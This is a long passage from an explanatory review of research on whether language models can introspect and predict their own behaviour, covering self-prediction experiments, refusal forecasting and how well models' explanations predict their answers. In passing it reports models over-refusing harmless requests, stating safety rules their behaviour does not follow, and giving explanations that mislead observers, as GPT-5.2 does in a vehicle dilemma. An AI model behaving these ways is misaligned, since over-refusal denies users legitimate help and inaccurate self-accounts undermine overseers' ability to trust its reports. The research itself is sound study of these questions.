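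They define introspection so that they can measure it. A model, M1, knows a fact by introspection if M1 reports the fact correctly and a stronger model, M2, does not, even though M2 has M1's training data and gets the same question. The fact that the second digit of 9 × 4 is 6 resembles the facts in the experiment, but it doesn't qualify because many models could work it out. "I am GPT-4o from OpenAI" doesn't qualify either, because GPT-4o probably learned that in training or read it in its prompt.

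The experiment doesn't quite meet this definition, since M2 never gets all of M1's training data. The researchers instead give M2 many examples of M1's behaviour and assume these are about as useful for the task. They also concede in a footnote that if M2 fails, that doesn't prove nobody could derive the fact.

The procedure has five steps:

1. The researchers ask a model ordinary questions and record its answers.
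2. They extract a property of each answer, such as its second character.
3. They fine-tune the model to predict these properties from the questions, using 30,000 examples. The result is M1.
4. They fine-tune a different model on the same number and mix of facts about M1. The result is M2.
5. They test both on M1's behaviour in six sets of tasks that they kept out of the training.

M2 learns from the answers M1 gives after M1 has been fine-tuned, because fine-tuning slightly changes M1's answers and M2 would otherwise learn the old ones. The researchers think this setup gives M2 a small advantage, since M2 trains on exactly the behaviour it will have to predict.

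This is one of their questions beside the prompt it refers to:

| | Ordinary prompt | Hypothetical question |
|---|---|---|
| What the model reads | "What is the next country? Laos, Peru, Fiji" | "Suppose you were asked the following", then the ordinary prompt, then a question about the 2nd character of its response |
| What it should write | Its own choice of country, here "Togo" | "o" |

No particular country has to come after Fiji, so knowing geography isn't enough to answer the question. The model has to produce "o" without first writing "Togo", and the researchers don't let it write out any reasoning. They ask about a property of the output because a model asked for its full output could ignore the hypothetical wording and answer the ordinary prompt.

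Other questions concern whether the model would continue a number sequence with an even number, or whether it would answer a quiz question with B or D. In some questions, the model first chooses between two courses of action, such as charging a company's customers for software updates or not charging them. It then predicts whether it would pick the option that brings in more money.

As with Zeng and colleagues' tasks, a predictor can score well on some of these questions just from a model's overall tendencies. A second character has many more possible values than a yes-or-no answer, so a much lower score on predicting it could be impressive. Binder and colleagues therefore compare each score with the score from always guessing the most common answer to that type of question. They count a model as having failed if it doesn't beat this baseline.

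### Self-prediction against cross-prediction

Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 32.6 percent of the time on the tasks kept for testing, Meta's open model Llama 3.1 70B 26.4 percent, and GPT-3.5 16.3 percent. Only GPT-4o did better than always guessing the most common answer, and only slightly. Fine-tuning raised the scores to 49.4, 48.5 and 37.3 percent, respectively.

The central result is a comparison between Llama and GPT-4o, with each predicting both itself and the other:

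| Predictor | Accuracy on Llama 70B's behaviour | Accuracy on GPT-4o's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

Each model predicts itself better than the other model does, Llama by 16.7 percentage points and GPT-4o by 12.8. If one model were just better at this kind of task, it would have the higher score in both columns. GPT-4o is generally the more capable model, so a lack of ability is unlikely to explain its low score on Llama. GPT-4 also predicted itself better than other models did. GPT-3.5's advantage was statistically significant, but at 0.8 points it is too small to mean much.

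A shortage of examples does not seem to explain M2's lower accuracy. When the researchers varied the number of examples GPT-4o learned from, its accuracy in predicting Llama stopped improving meaningfully after about 10,000 and levelled off at 35.2 percent, 13.3 points below Llama's own score.

So more facts of the same kind wouldn't close the gap, but a different kind of information might. Llama's tendency to follow one country with another presumably comes from its training text, and a list of second letters is a poor substitute for that text. The plateau is good evidence that M1 has information M2 lacks, but weaker evidence that no outsider could get it.

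Binder and colleagues consider several other explanations, including that M1 had memorised more facts about itself before the experiment began. They reply that its scores before training were weak and that self-prediction training helped much more than cross-prediction training. This doesn't fully exclude memorised knowledge, because M1 might already have stored the information and learned only in training how to apply it to an unfamiliar kind of question.

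Self-prediction training might also make a model's behaviour simpler. A model that learned to continue every animal sequence with "cat" would be easy to predict. To control for this, the researchers resampled the prompts so that the model's answers were about equally varied before and after training, and the results held. M1 might also follow an obvious rule, such as repeating the last item in a sequence. But a capable M2 should learn such a rule from the examples, so M1 would have no advantage.

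Some readers objected to the wording of the questions. One reader on the forum LessWrong, where the team presented the work as *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, suggested that putting a question inside a hypothetical is closer to rephrasing it than to probing introspection. For example, someone could ask for the second letter of the next country after Laos, Peru and Fiji without mentioning the model. A model that continues the list with "Togo" would answer "o" whether or not the question mentioned the model.

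The reply on the forum was that models can't be treating the hypothetical questions as rephrasings of the ordinary ones, because they do badly on them without fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 predicted its own behavior even less accurately than Llama did. This shows that the hypothetical form is harder than the ordinary one, but a trained model may still not take the question to be about itself. Training may just have taught it to find a word and then inspect its letters. Asking M1 the question about countries with and without the words "your response" would help test this.

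In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), Song and colleagues further object that models are better at predicting models similar to themselves, and M1 is most similar to itself.

### Predicting how likely each answer is

M1's training examples included only its most likely answer to each prompt. They did not include that answer's probability or the other answers M1 might have given. If M1 can still predict the probabilities of its answers, that information must have come from somewhere other than the examples.

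Suppose a model continues a list of animals with "cat" 60 percent of the time, "bear" 30 percent and "bat" 10 percent. The second letter is then "a" 70 percent of the time and "e" 30 percent. A perfectly calibrated self-predictor would give those same probabilities when asked about the second letter. A model that gave "a" only 50 percent would be off by 20 percentage points.

Binder and colleagues measured this with 1,000 prompts held out of training, sampling each one 20 times. They reported the mean absolute deviation, which is the average distance between the predicted and actual probabilities. For Llama predicting itself, it was 23.0 before self-prediction training and 8.7 after. For GPT-4o trained to predict Llama, it was 21.3. The self-trained models' predictions also tracked their second and third most likely answers, which the training examples did not include.

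This seems harder to explain by memorised facts than the accuracy scores are. A model might learn that it often says "cat", but it would have to learn much more to predict how its preferences vary from one list of animals to the next. However, the figures for Llama come from one property of one task. GPT-4o did well on various other properties, but Llama improved less on them.

### Predicting behaviour after it changes

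If M1 had only memorised facts about its behaviour, those facts would go out of date when its behaviour changed. To test this, the researchers took a GPT-4o model that had already learned to predict itself and fine-tuned it again on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to ordinary prompts. None of these examples contained a hypothetical question, so the new training data included no descriptions of GPT-4o's changed behaviour.

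They then compared GPT-4o's predictions with its new and old answers on prompts that were outside this training and on which its behaviour had changed. The predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4 percent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 percent. GPT-4's results were similar, and GPT-3.5's were weaker.

The averages cover some very different results:

| Property | Predictions that match new behaviour | Predictions that match old behaviour |
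|---|---|---|
| First word | 43.6% | 22.5% |
| Second character | 33.8% | 23.7% |
| Third character | 24.9% | 18.3% |
| Whether the choice fits an ethical stance, such as seeking wealth | 76.0% | 24.0% |
| Whether the answer is among certain options | 66.4% | 33.6% |

The last two rows each sum to 100 because those questions have yes-or-no answers, so when the behaviour changed, a prediction had to match either the old answer or the new one. A coin toss would match the new behaviour half the time. The gaps in these rows somewhat overstate the difference, since each point the new behaviour gains is a point the old one loses. On the second and third characters, the predictions favoured the new behaviour by only 10.1 and 6.6 points.

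The team calls this indirect evidence. Their argument assumes that another model given the same 1,000 examples would not have changed in the same way on prompts it hadn't seen. That is plausible for the second letter of a country's name but less certain for an ethical stance, because another model might notice that Claude usually avoids the greedy option and expect a model trained on Claude's answers to do the same.

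### Self-simulation

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts itself by self-simulation, which means internally computing its output and then reading off a property of the result. Their example is the unfinished sentence "Near the summits of Mount". Asked for the second character of its continuation, the model would work in two stages:

1. In its earlier layers, it works out what it would write next, which is "Fuji".
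2. In its later layers, it finds the second character of that word and writes "u".

M1 would predict its own answer using the same computation as when it completes the sentence normally, but without writing the word down. M2 is at a disadvantage because its own computation might produce "Everest", and it would then have to correct for the difference between itself and M1.

This account fits the other results well. A model that weighs several continuations internally would have the information it needs to make calibrated predictions. If further training changes its continuations, its simulation will change too, without the model having to learn new facts about itself. An untrained model might be able to do each stage separately without knowing how to combine them. But the team describes self-simulation as speculation. Their experiments compare what models write, and they didn't check whether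 a model internally represents "Fuji" before it answers "u".

Self-simulation would also be limited to short outputs. A model writes a story one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before, so a 300-token story takes 300 runs through the model's layers. When someone asks what name the main character would have and allows no written reasoning, the model must begin its answer after a single run. That might be enough to work out the next word, but it isn't enough to work out a whole story.

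A model could avoid this limit if it had a general description of its habits. For instance, it might know that it usually gives detectives the same name, which would be enough to make a good guess without simulation. The experiments therefore also provide some evidence about this kind of knowledge.

### Where the advantage disappears

The models couldn't reliably predict properties of longer outputs, such as the stories and reviews they would write, including the name of a story's main character. Even after training, GPT-4o couldn't predict the third word of its output better than a baseline that always guessed the most common answer.

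We would expect this result if the models were simulating themselves, and it also suggests that they had no good general description of their own writing to use instead. If M1's advantage comes from simulating the next word or two, it won't extend to most of what people would like to know about a model. For example, a user who wonders how an assistant will handle a delicate request is interested in whole paragraphs.

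Detecting sycophancy is a more practical test, because it would be useful if a model could tell when it had leaned towards an opinion the user expressed. Binder and colleagues tested whether models could detect that an opinion in the prompt had influenced their answer. The models could not, and the team found no sign of privileged access.

Self-simulation is again a possible explanation. To detect its own bias, a model would have to work out its answer with and without the opinion, then compare the two.

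The training also transferred poorly to other tests of self-knowledge. The team tested the fine-tuned models on the Situational Awareness Dataset and on tasks where copies of a model have to coordinate their answers without communicating. The models improved on a task that closely resembled their training, but not consistently on the others. The fine-tuning therefore seems to have taught a specific skill, since general access to internal states would probably have improved results on at least a few of the less similar tests.

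None of this undermines the positive result for short outputs. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* accepts that models are better at modelling themselves than at modelling others, and attributes this to a model's access to its own learned abstractions, but prefers the term "self-modeling". *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) also accepts that an observer can't recover a simulated response from the prompt alone, but sets a further condition for calling the process introspection.

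### Later versions of the test

The original experiment used models from 2024 or earlier, and there seems to be no published rerun of its tasks on a leading 2026 model. Other groups have kept the comparison between a model and an outsider but changed what both must predict. Their results conflict, and the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence for privileged access as mixed.

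*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) compares models' explanations of their own behaviour with explanations by other models, and finds that the models' own are more useful for predicting what they will do. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) has models predict their behaviour across different contexts, and presents its cross-model baseline as a stronger control than an outsider fine-tuned on a limited set of examples. In *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), a small model trained only on ordinary answers, with no hypothetical questions, learned to predict its first or second word.

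*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) stays closer to the original design but has models predict whether their own and other models' answers will be correct. The researchers tested five families of models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and found no consistent advantage for self-prediction. Kadavath and colleagues had found a modest advantage in 2022, with two models of about equal ability.

The study fine-tuned models with LoRA, which leaves a model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. LoRA might suit one model better than another, which could hide or imitate a self-prediction advantage. Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B have the same number of layers and the same internal width, so LoRA should work about equally well on both. Neither was consistently better at predicting itself. The study also tested models without fine-tuning, in case the training had obscured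 any self-knowledge, and again found no systematic advantage.

This doesn't directly contradict Binder and colleagues. Whether a model gets a question right depends largely on how hard the question is, which another model can judge, whereas the country it will name after Fiji depends on its own tendencies. Binder and colleagues also chose tasks on which different models tend to give different answers, which gave M1 more room to outperform M2 at predicting M1's answers. In some of the correctness tests, the predictor could already see the answer it had to judge, so simulating that answer would not have helped.

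*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic and its fellows programme, tested whether models could predict if an edit to a prompt would change their behaviour. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B had to explain a short program containing the function `randomNum(max, min)`. It claimed that `randomNum(10, 2)` returns numbers from 2 to 9, but the code returns numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 replies, but in only one of 30 when the researchers renamed the two inputs `a` and `b`. The names "max" and "min" had apparently misled it.

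The team collected many such cases automatically. An investigating model looked for odd behaviour in a target model's replies, proposed edits to the prompt, and measured how often the behaviour occurred with and without each edit. The team counted an edit as having an effect if it changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as having none if it changed the rate by at most 15. They could then ask the target a yes-or-no question about whether a particular edit would change what it had done.

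To test for privileged access, Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, each on cases about itself and on cases about the other. The training made the models better at the task in general, but each model did as well on cases about the other as the other did on cases about itself.

These models have about 8 billion parameters, compared with 70 billion for the Llama model that predicted itself so well in the original experiment. Their task also requires more than a short simulation, since the model would have to work out how a whole reply would differ after an edit. It is more like the sycophancy test, where Binder and colleagues also found no advantage. Running the second-character questions on the same two small models would show whether model size or the type of task explains the different results.

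Researchers disagree about the result even for questions like the sycophancy test. In what Karvonen and colleagues call the hint setting, the prompt suggests an answer, and the model must say whether its own answer would change without the suggestion. They note that Li and colleagues (2026) did find privileged access in this setting.

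## Self-prediction without special training: next words, dilemmas and refusals

Binder and colleagues had to fine-tune their models before most of them could predict themselves at all, which leaves open whether models can do so as released. *Me, Myself, and π*, a March 2026 paper by four researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, introduced a benchmark for this called Introspect-Bench. It reported scores for ten models with no extra training, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash.

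The benchmark has 796 items in four tasks. In the first, the model reads a writing prompt and predicts a particular word, such as the third, of the answer it would give. In the second, it predicts how it would resolve an ethical dilemma after thinking it through. In the third, it sees a text that it wrote and picks which of several similar prompts led to it. In the fourth, which resembles the party game Heads Up, the model writes ten clues to a secret word, and a fresh copy of the model has to guess the word.

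In the first two tasks, as in Binder and colleagues' test, the model must predict without writing out any reasoning. The difficulty of the word task depends on how far ahead the model has to look, but the paper describes predicting up to ten words in the main text and only the first three in the appendix.

### Scores and the comparison with peers

The researchers also had each model attempt the tasks on behalf of the others. On average, models scored higher on themselves than their peers scored on them (p = 0.021). Every model is both predictor and target, so differences in general ability should largely cancel out. The paper describes the comparison group once as all the peers and once as the best-scoring ones, but using the best-scoring peers would only make it harder for a model to come out ahead on itself.

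The published scores give some idea of which tasks the advantage comes from:

| Task | Lowest and highest of the ten models | Average of the ten | Row labelled "Self Introspection" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a later word | 38.2 to 60.4 | 52.3 | 54.6 |
| Dilemmas | 54.1 to 70.3 | 62.5 | 68.7 |
| Picking the prompt | 36.3 to 60.7 | 43.4 | 39.1 |
| Heads Up | 91.0 to 99.2 | 95.3 | 94.4 |

The paper doesn't explain the last column. The ten models' scores can't just be self-prediction scores, because Qwen3 235B ranks fourth overall and the researchers say it was by far the worst at predicting itself. If the ten scores are each model's average over different targets, and the last column is the average for models predicting themselves, then the self-prediction advantage is about 6 points on dilemmas and 2 on words, with none on the other two tasks.

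Any good guesser can solve a set of clues, so doing well at Heads Up is weak evidence of self-knowledge. The best model differs by task. Llama 3.3 70B leads on words and dilemmas, Grok 4.1 Fast on picking the prompt, and GPT-4o on Heads Up, so the benchmark doesn't seem to measure a single ability.

The peers were weaker observers than the one in Binder and colleagues' design, which was trained on thousands of examples of the target's behaviour. The peers had no such training, so a peer asked for the third word of GPT-4o's story could do little better than give the third word of its own. The result suggests that the prompt alone isn't enough to predict everything a model will do, but a peer shown a few dozen of GPT-4o's stories might have matched GPT-4o's accuracy.

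### Forecasting a reasoned choice

The dilemma task is the most ambitious because the model's final choice depends on reasoning it hasn't done yet. The researchers combined six moral conflicts, such as truth versus harm, with five relationships, five settings and five complications. For each of the 750 combinations, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a dilemma with two actions, A and B. Three models judged every dilemma, and the researchers kept the 196 on which the judges disagreed strongly enough.

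For each one, they collect three pairs of probabilities from the model being tested:

1. For the reasoned choice, p, the model works through the dilemma step by step and then gives its probabilities of choosing A and B. The researchers average ten runs.
2. For the forecast, p′, they tell the model that it is about to reason through the dilemma and ask it to predict, without doing so, what it will conclude.
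3. For the immediate choice, p*, the model gives its probabilities straight away, and the prompt doesn't mention any later reasoning.

The immediate choice is the control. If a model's first reaction usually matched its considered view, it could forecast the second by reporting the first. The researchers therefore ask whether the forecast is closer than the immediate choice to the reasoned one. They measure distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same:

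KL(p‖q) = p(A) log₂ [p(A)/q(A)] + p(B) log₂ [p(B)/q(B)].

Suppose a model chooses A with probability 0.8 after reasoning. If it chose A with probability 0.5 when answering immediately, the distance between the two distributions is 0.28 bits. If it forecast a probability of 0.7, the forecast's distance from the reasoned choice is only 0.04 bits, so the forecast contains information that the immediate answer lacked.

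GPT-5.2's forecasts were much closer to its conclusions after reasoning than its immediate choices were. The researchers tested the model at five levels of reasoning effort, from none to extra high, and say the result "definitively shows" that models have latent access to their long-term behaviour.

That is too strong, because KL divergence rises steeply for confident mistakes, and a model can reduce it just by hedging. Say a model would give A a probability of 0.6 after reasoning but gives it 0.95 at first. The divergence is 0.80 bits, whereas a 50–50 forecast, which anyone could make without reading the dilemma, would reduce it to 0.03 bits. If a request for a forecast makes GPT-5.2 less extreme, its forecasts will improve even if it cannot predict its conclusion. A comparison with a constant 50–50 forecast would show how much of the improvement comes from hedging.

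The GPT-5.2 result also comes from comparing two of the model's own answers, with no other model involved. Another model might have predicted equally well what GPT-5.2 would decide after careful thought.

### The proposed mechanism

To find out why forecasts differ from immediate choices, the researchers examined a smaller open model, Qwen3-32B. They measured how far it leaned towards A or B at each layer and found that forecasting and immediate runs diverged at layer 60. In that layer, the model spread its attention (the weight it gives to each earlier piece of text) more evenly when forecasting, which the researchers call attention diffusion. Copying the attention pattern from forecasting runs into immediate ones reproduced 23.9 percent of the shift in the model's leaning.

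So about three quarters of the shift has some other source. Some of the diffusion may simply come from the forecasting prompt being longer, which gives the model more text to attend to. The researchers conjecture that diffuse attention leads to a broader analysis of the dilemma. If so, the process is first-order, meaning that the model reasons more about the dilemma itself and need not represent its own future decision.

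They also propose how models might learn to predict themselves without being taught to. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 500 questions so that the first or second word of its answer would be an arbitrary word from a list of 50. Then they asked the model what its first or second word would likely be. It became better at naming the words it had learned to write, although it had not been trained on any questions about itself.

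This may be only a learned association. If training ties a question about volcanoes to the word "lantern", "lantern" may come up whenever that question appears, whatever else the prompt contains. The researchers also restricted the model's output to the 50 words, which makes this more likely. They could check by asking the trained model how somebody else would begin an answer to the volcano question. If it still outputs "lantern", it hasn't learned anything about itself.

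### Can models foresee their own refusals?

Predicting whether a model will refuse a request would be more useful than predicting the third word of its reply. Refusing here means declining because a request seems harmful, not abstaining for lack of knowledge. A refusal may run to several sentences, but *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) cites work that found safety behaviour concentrated in the first few tokens of a reply. A model might therefore be able to predict whether it will refuse by simulating only the start of its reply.

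Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, tested this with Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Llama 3.1 405B. The procedure has three steps:

1. The model reads a request and predicts whether it would refuse. It also rates its confidence and the request's harmfulness, both from 1 to 5.
2. In a fresh context, with no memory of the prediction, the model receives the same request and responds.
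3. A classifier labels the response as a full or partial refusal, or as full or partial compliance. Partial refusals count as refusals.

The 300 base requests cover ten topics, including weapons, fraud and self-harm, and five harm levels, from clearly safe educational questions at Level 1 to clearly harmful requests at Level 5. Each request has two paraphrases, making 900 wordings in total.

The models did well overall:

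| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 93.0% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 80.0% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 3.51 | 3.25 | 2.40 | 3.29 |
| Bias (c) | −0.42 | +0.33 | +0.18 | −0.86 |
| Calibration error | 0.048 | 0.017 | 0.095 | 0.216 |
| Correct when confidence was 5 | 96.4% | 98.3% | 89.8% | 76.3% |

The measures d′ and c are the ones Servajean and Servajean used, and here a negative c means a model predicts refusal too readily. Llama is about as good as the Claude models at distinguishing requests it will refuse from those it will answer, but it predicts far more refusals than it makes. Accuracy and calibration improved from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5, but d′ fell slightly. Gondil sees an improvement between the two models, but the newer one may just be less inclined to predict refusals that don't happen.

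Sonnet 4.5's calibration error is close to zero, which would be perfect calibration. It gave 85 percent of its predictions the top confidence rating, and Gondil suggests trusting those and sending the rest to a person. This would backfire with Llama, because 76.3 percent of its most confident predictions were right, compared with about 94 percent of the others, as implied by its overall accuracy.

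### Where the errors gather

Sonnet 4 made 58 of its 63 errors at two levels in the middle of the scale. It was wrong about 9.0 percent of the wordings at Level 3, which Gondil labels borderline, and 20.7 percent at Level 4, labelled likely harmful. In 60 of the 63 errors, it predicted a refusal and then complied. GPT-5.2's errors were more evenly split. It wrongly predicted a refusal 45 times and failed to predict one 55 times. It made four fifths of these errors with the highest confidence.

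The hardest topics also varied by model. Gondil describes weapons as the hardest topic across models, but GPT-5.2 did worse on hate speech (82.2 percent) and fraud (84.4 percent), while the Claude models were almost perfect on hate speech. Gondil suggests that models predict themselves best where safety training has given them a clear policy, and worst where legitimate and harmful uses overlap.

All four models were less accurate on requests that they refused in some wordings and answered in others. On these, the Claude models were right 75 to 79 percent of the time and GPT-5.2 was right 66 to 69 percent. A model that makes the same prediction for all three wordings of such a request can be right on at most two of them, or 67 percent. The Claude models did somewhat better, so they must have picked up on some differences between wordings.

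Gondil also reports that models are rarely undecided, since almost no request had a refusal rate between 40 and 60 percent. But the design could hardly have produced such rates, because if a model responds once to each of three wordings, its refusal rate can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100 percent.

The results also depend on what counts as a refusal. When Gondil counted only full refusals, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 88.9 to 56.8 percent, while Llama's barely changed. GPT-5.2 and the Claude models often decline part of a request and help with the rest, which they can't predict with a yes-or-no answer.

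### The missing outside observer

Gondil reports no comparison with an outside observer, so the high accuracy can't establish privileged access. A reader who has never used Claude can guess that it will explain how vaccines work and won't help with a bomb. The prediction prompt also asks the model to rate the request's harm, and it could base its prediction on that judgment alone.

The study's figures suggest that an observer who saw only the harm levels might predict Sonnet 4's refusals about as well as Sonnet 4 did. Suppose the observer predicts refusal at Levels 4 and 5 and compliance below that. Gondil gives actual refusal rates of 0.3 percent at Level 3 and 57 percent at Level 4. If these are Sonnet 4's rates, and it answered everything at the lowest two levels and refused everything at the highest, the observer would be right about 92.7 percent of the time, compared with 93.0 percent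 for Sonnet 4 itself. Under these assumptions, Sonnet 4 would have refused about 236 of the 900 wordings, which agrees with its reported d′ and c.

Sonnet 4 and the observer would make different mistakes, though. Sonnet 4 was right on 79.3 percent of Level 4 wordings, compared with 57 percent for the observer. At Level 3, Sonnet 4 was right on 91.0 percent, while the observer would be almost perfect. So Sonnet 4 had useful information about the Level 4 requests beyond their label, but another model that read those requests might have it too. Gondil gave all four models the same base requests, so one could test this by checking whether Sonnet 4.5's forecasts match GPT-5.2's refusals as well as GPT-5.2's own forecasts do.

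Earlier work suggests that outsiders can predict refusals fairly well. Reuter and Schulze (2023), in *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, trained a classifier to predict ChatGPT's refusals from the question alone, and it was right on 76 percent of 985 test questions. That is lower than Gondil's scores, but the questions were different and the classifier was much simpler than a current language model. In *FalseReject* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused about 67 percent of the prompts that GPT-4.5 refused, and GPT-4.5 refused about 77 percent of those that Claude refused.

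Self-knowledge could help a model predict the rest of the variation. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that 21 models refused between 0.26 and 40.70 percent of harmless requests. But an observer could learn how strict a model is in general from a modest sample of its replies. A test of self-knowledge would therefore have to check whether a model can predict its replies to the particular requests on which it is more or less strict than usual.

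### General rules and newer models

Models look much worse when they state a general policy than when they predict one response. Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, asked four models to describe their rules for 45 categories of harm, then tested them on harmful requests. Llama 3.3 70B's stated rules were to refuse without exception in 36 categories, but its behaviour matched its rules 24.5 percent of the time on average. The average match was 29.4 percent for DeepSeek-V3.1, 54.5 percent for GPT-4.1 and 80.0 percent for o4-mini, which gave no testable rule for 13 categories.

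These scores don't measure self-knowledge very well, because every testable rule counts as a prediction of refusal on the harmful requests. A model that refused everything would score perfectly on those requests, whatever policy it had described. Many of the requests were reworded versions of others, and rewording cut GPT-4.1's refusal rate from 67 to 23 percent. A model may correctly describe how it treats plainly worded requests but fail to predict how much rewording changes its behavior.

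Nobody appears to have repeated Gondil's test on models released in 2026, but Zeng and colleagues' benchmark includes some related questions. One involved a question about substances that bodybuilders abuse, which Claude Opus 4.7 had answered in all five trials. The model had to say which of three added instructions would most change whether it refused, and it chose the wrong one. Across all the tasks, the best of the 18 ranked models, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored only 0.147 on a scale where 0 matches the simple baseline and 1 is the maximum.

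## Can an observer predict a model from what it says about itself?

A model can also describe its behaviour in whole sentences instead of forecasting a single word or a refusal. After judging that a patient has heart disease, it will readily say that it based the judgment on the patient's age and chest pain. If that account is accurate, a reader should be better able to predict how the model will judge the next patient. Researchers can test this without looking inside the model by giving the account to an observer and checking whether the observer's predictions improve.

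They call what they are measuring counterfactual simulatability. Simulatability is how well an observer can predict a model's outputs, and a counterfactual here is a question that differs from the original in some small way. The procedure has five steps:

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. The researchers choose a related question, such as one about a similar but older patient.
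3. An observer, which may be a person or a second model, sees the original question, the model's answer and the new question, and predicts the model's answer to the new one.
4. The observer makes the prediction again, this time with the model's explanation.
5. The model answers the new question separately, and the researchers score both predictions against its answer.

Models often treat similar cases alike, so an observer can get many new answers right by repeating the old one. The researchers therefore look at how much accuracy improves from step 3 to step 4. The observer also has much less information than Binder and colleagues' trained outsider.

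### How much an explanation adds

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* introduces a score for this improvement, called normalised simulatability gain (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

The denominator is the share of predictions that observers get wrong without the explanation, which is the largest possible gain. For GPT-5.2, observers were right 72.50 percent of the time without its explanations and 82.05 percent with them. That is a gain of 9.55 points out of a possible 27.50, so the NSG is 0.347. A score of 1 would mean that observers made no errors with the explanations, and a negative score would mean that the explanations made them less accurate.

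The team turned seven public datasets into questions with two possible answers. Six describe people, and the model predicts things such as whether a patient has diabetes, whether an employee will quit or whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year in 1994. The seventh consists of moral dilemmas about which pedestrians a vehicle should hit. For most questions, the team found related ones by looking for real records that differed from the original in at most two features. This avoids the medically absurd patients that automatic editing can produce. Each dataset provided 1,000 pairs of questions.

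The 18 models came from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, and the newest date from late 2025. Five models served as observers, and the team averaged their results. The last column below gives the share of cases in which all five observers predicted wrongly after reading the explanation.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | All observers wrong |
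|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

On average, explanations helped observers predict every model, with NSG ranging from 11.0 to 36.5 percent. Larger Qwen models gave more useful explanations, but the commercial models showed no clear trend with size. Explanations also helped more when the model stated higher confidence. This fits Kumaran's finding that stated confidence partly expresses commitment to an answer.

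Some failures don't show in the averages. NSG was 42.8 percent on the diabetes questions but only 6.0 percent on the moral dilemmas, where explanations from all the Gemma models made observers less accurate. In one failure, GPT-5.2 had to choose between going straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It went straight, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the team swapped the sexes, it swerved and hit the men, contrary to that principle.

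The team calls an explanation highly misleading if all five observers predict wrongly after reading it, which happened in about 5 to 15 percent of cases. The label is a little too strong, because the definition doesn't require that any observer was right beforehand, so some of these explanations may have failed to correct a mistake without causing one. Some failures also occur because the model answers the same question differently on different runs, which makes it impossible to predict perfectly. But this inconsistency doesn't explain most of the shortfall, since an observer who always knew Gemma 3 27B's most common answer would reach an NSG of 91.0 percent, compared with the measured 34.9 percent.

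### Borrowing another model's explanation

These gains don't yet show that a model knows anything special about itself. An explanation might help by pointing out which features of a patient matter medically, and any competent reader of the case could do that. To test whether self-knowledge contributed, the team replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer to the same question. Observers then used the replacement to predict the original model's next answer.

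This comparison is the test of privileged access because both explainers were given the same question and reached the same answer, so anything one can infer from the question and answer should be available to the other. If the model's own explanation still helps the observer more, it must contain something about that model that the other explanation lacks.

In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2 emphasised how recently the employee had joined, while Claude cited a combination of low salary, junior position, age and education. The two models gave different answers for a version of the employee who had been there longer and had more education. All five observers predicted each model's new answer correctly when they saw that model's own explanation, and wrongly when they saw the other model's.

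The overall advantage was consistent but small. The figures below are NSG scores, averaged over the top three models in each family:

| Family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

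A borrowed explanation thus provided 88 to 95 percent of the benefit. The remainder is smaller when measured in accuracy rather than NSG. Observers of the GPT-5 models were wrong about 28 percent of the time without an explanation, so 4.3 points of NSG amount to roughly 12 more correct predictions per 1,000. For Gemma, the gain is about five per 1,000.

The team considers one possible reason a model's explanation is better, which is that it can draw on written reasoning the other model hasn't seen. This may contribute, but the advantage also appeared without written reasoning. The Gemma models, which don't write out reasoning first, showed it, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched off, by 3.4 and 8.9 points.

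It is less clear that the advantage comes from a model's access to its own decision. The other model was explaining its own answer, not GPT-5.2's. Suppose GPT-5.2 tends to think that new employees quit. It will say so when it discusses the case and apply the same belief to the next employee. Its explanation then predicts its behaviour because the same belief produces both, even if it has no information about how it reached the first answer. GPT-5.2 might write much the same thing if asked why a typical manager would expect this employee to leave. The team doesn't report that comparison, which would help show whether the explanation is a report about the model.

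### People and model judges

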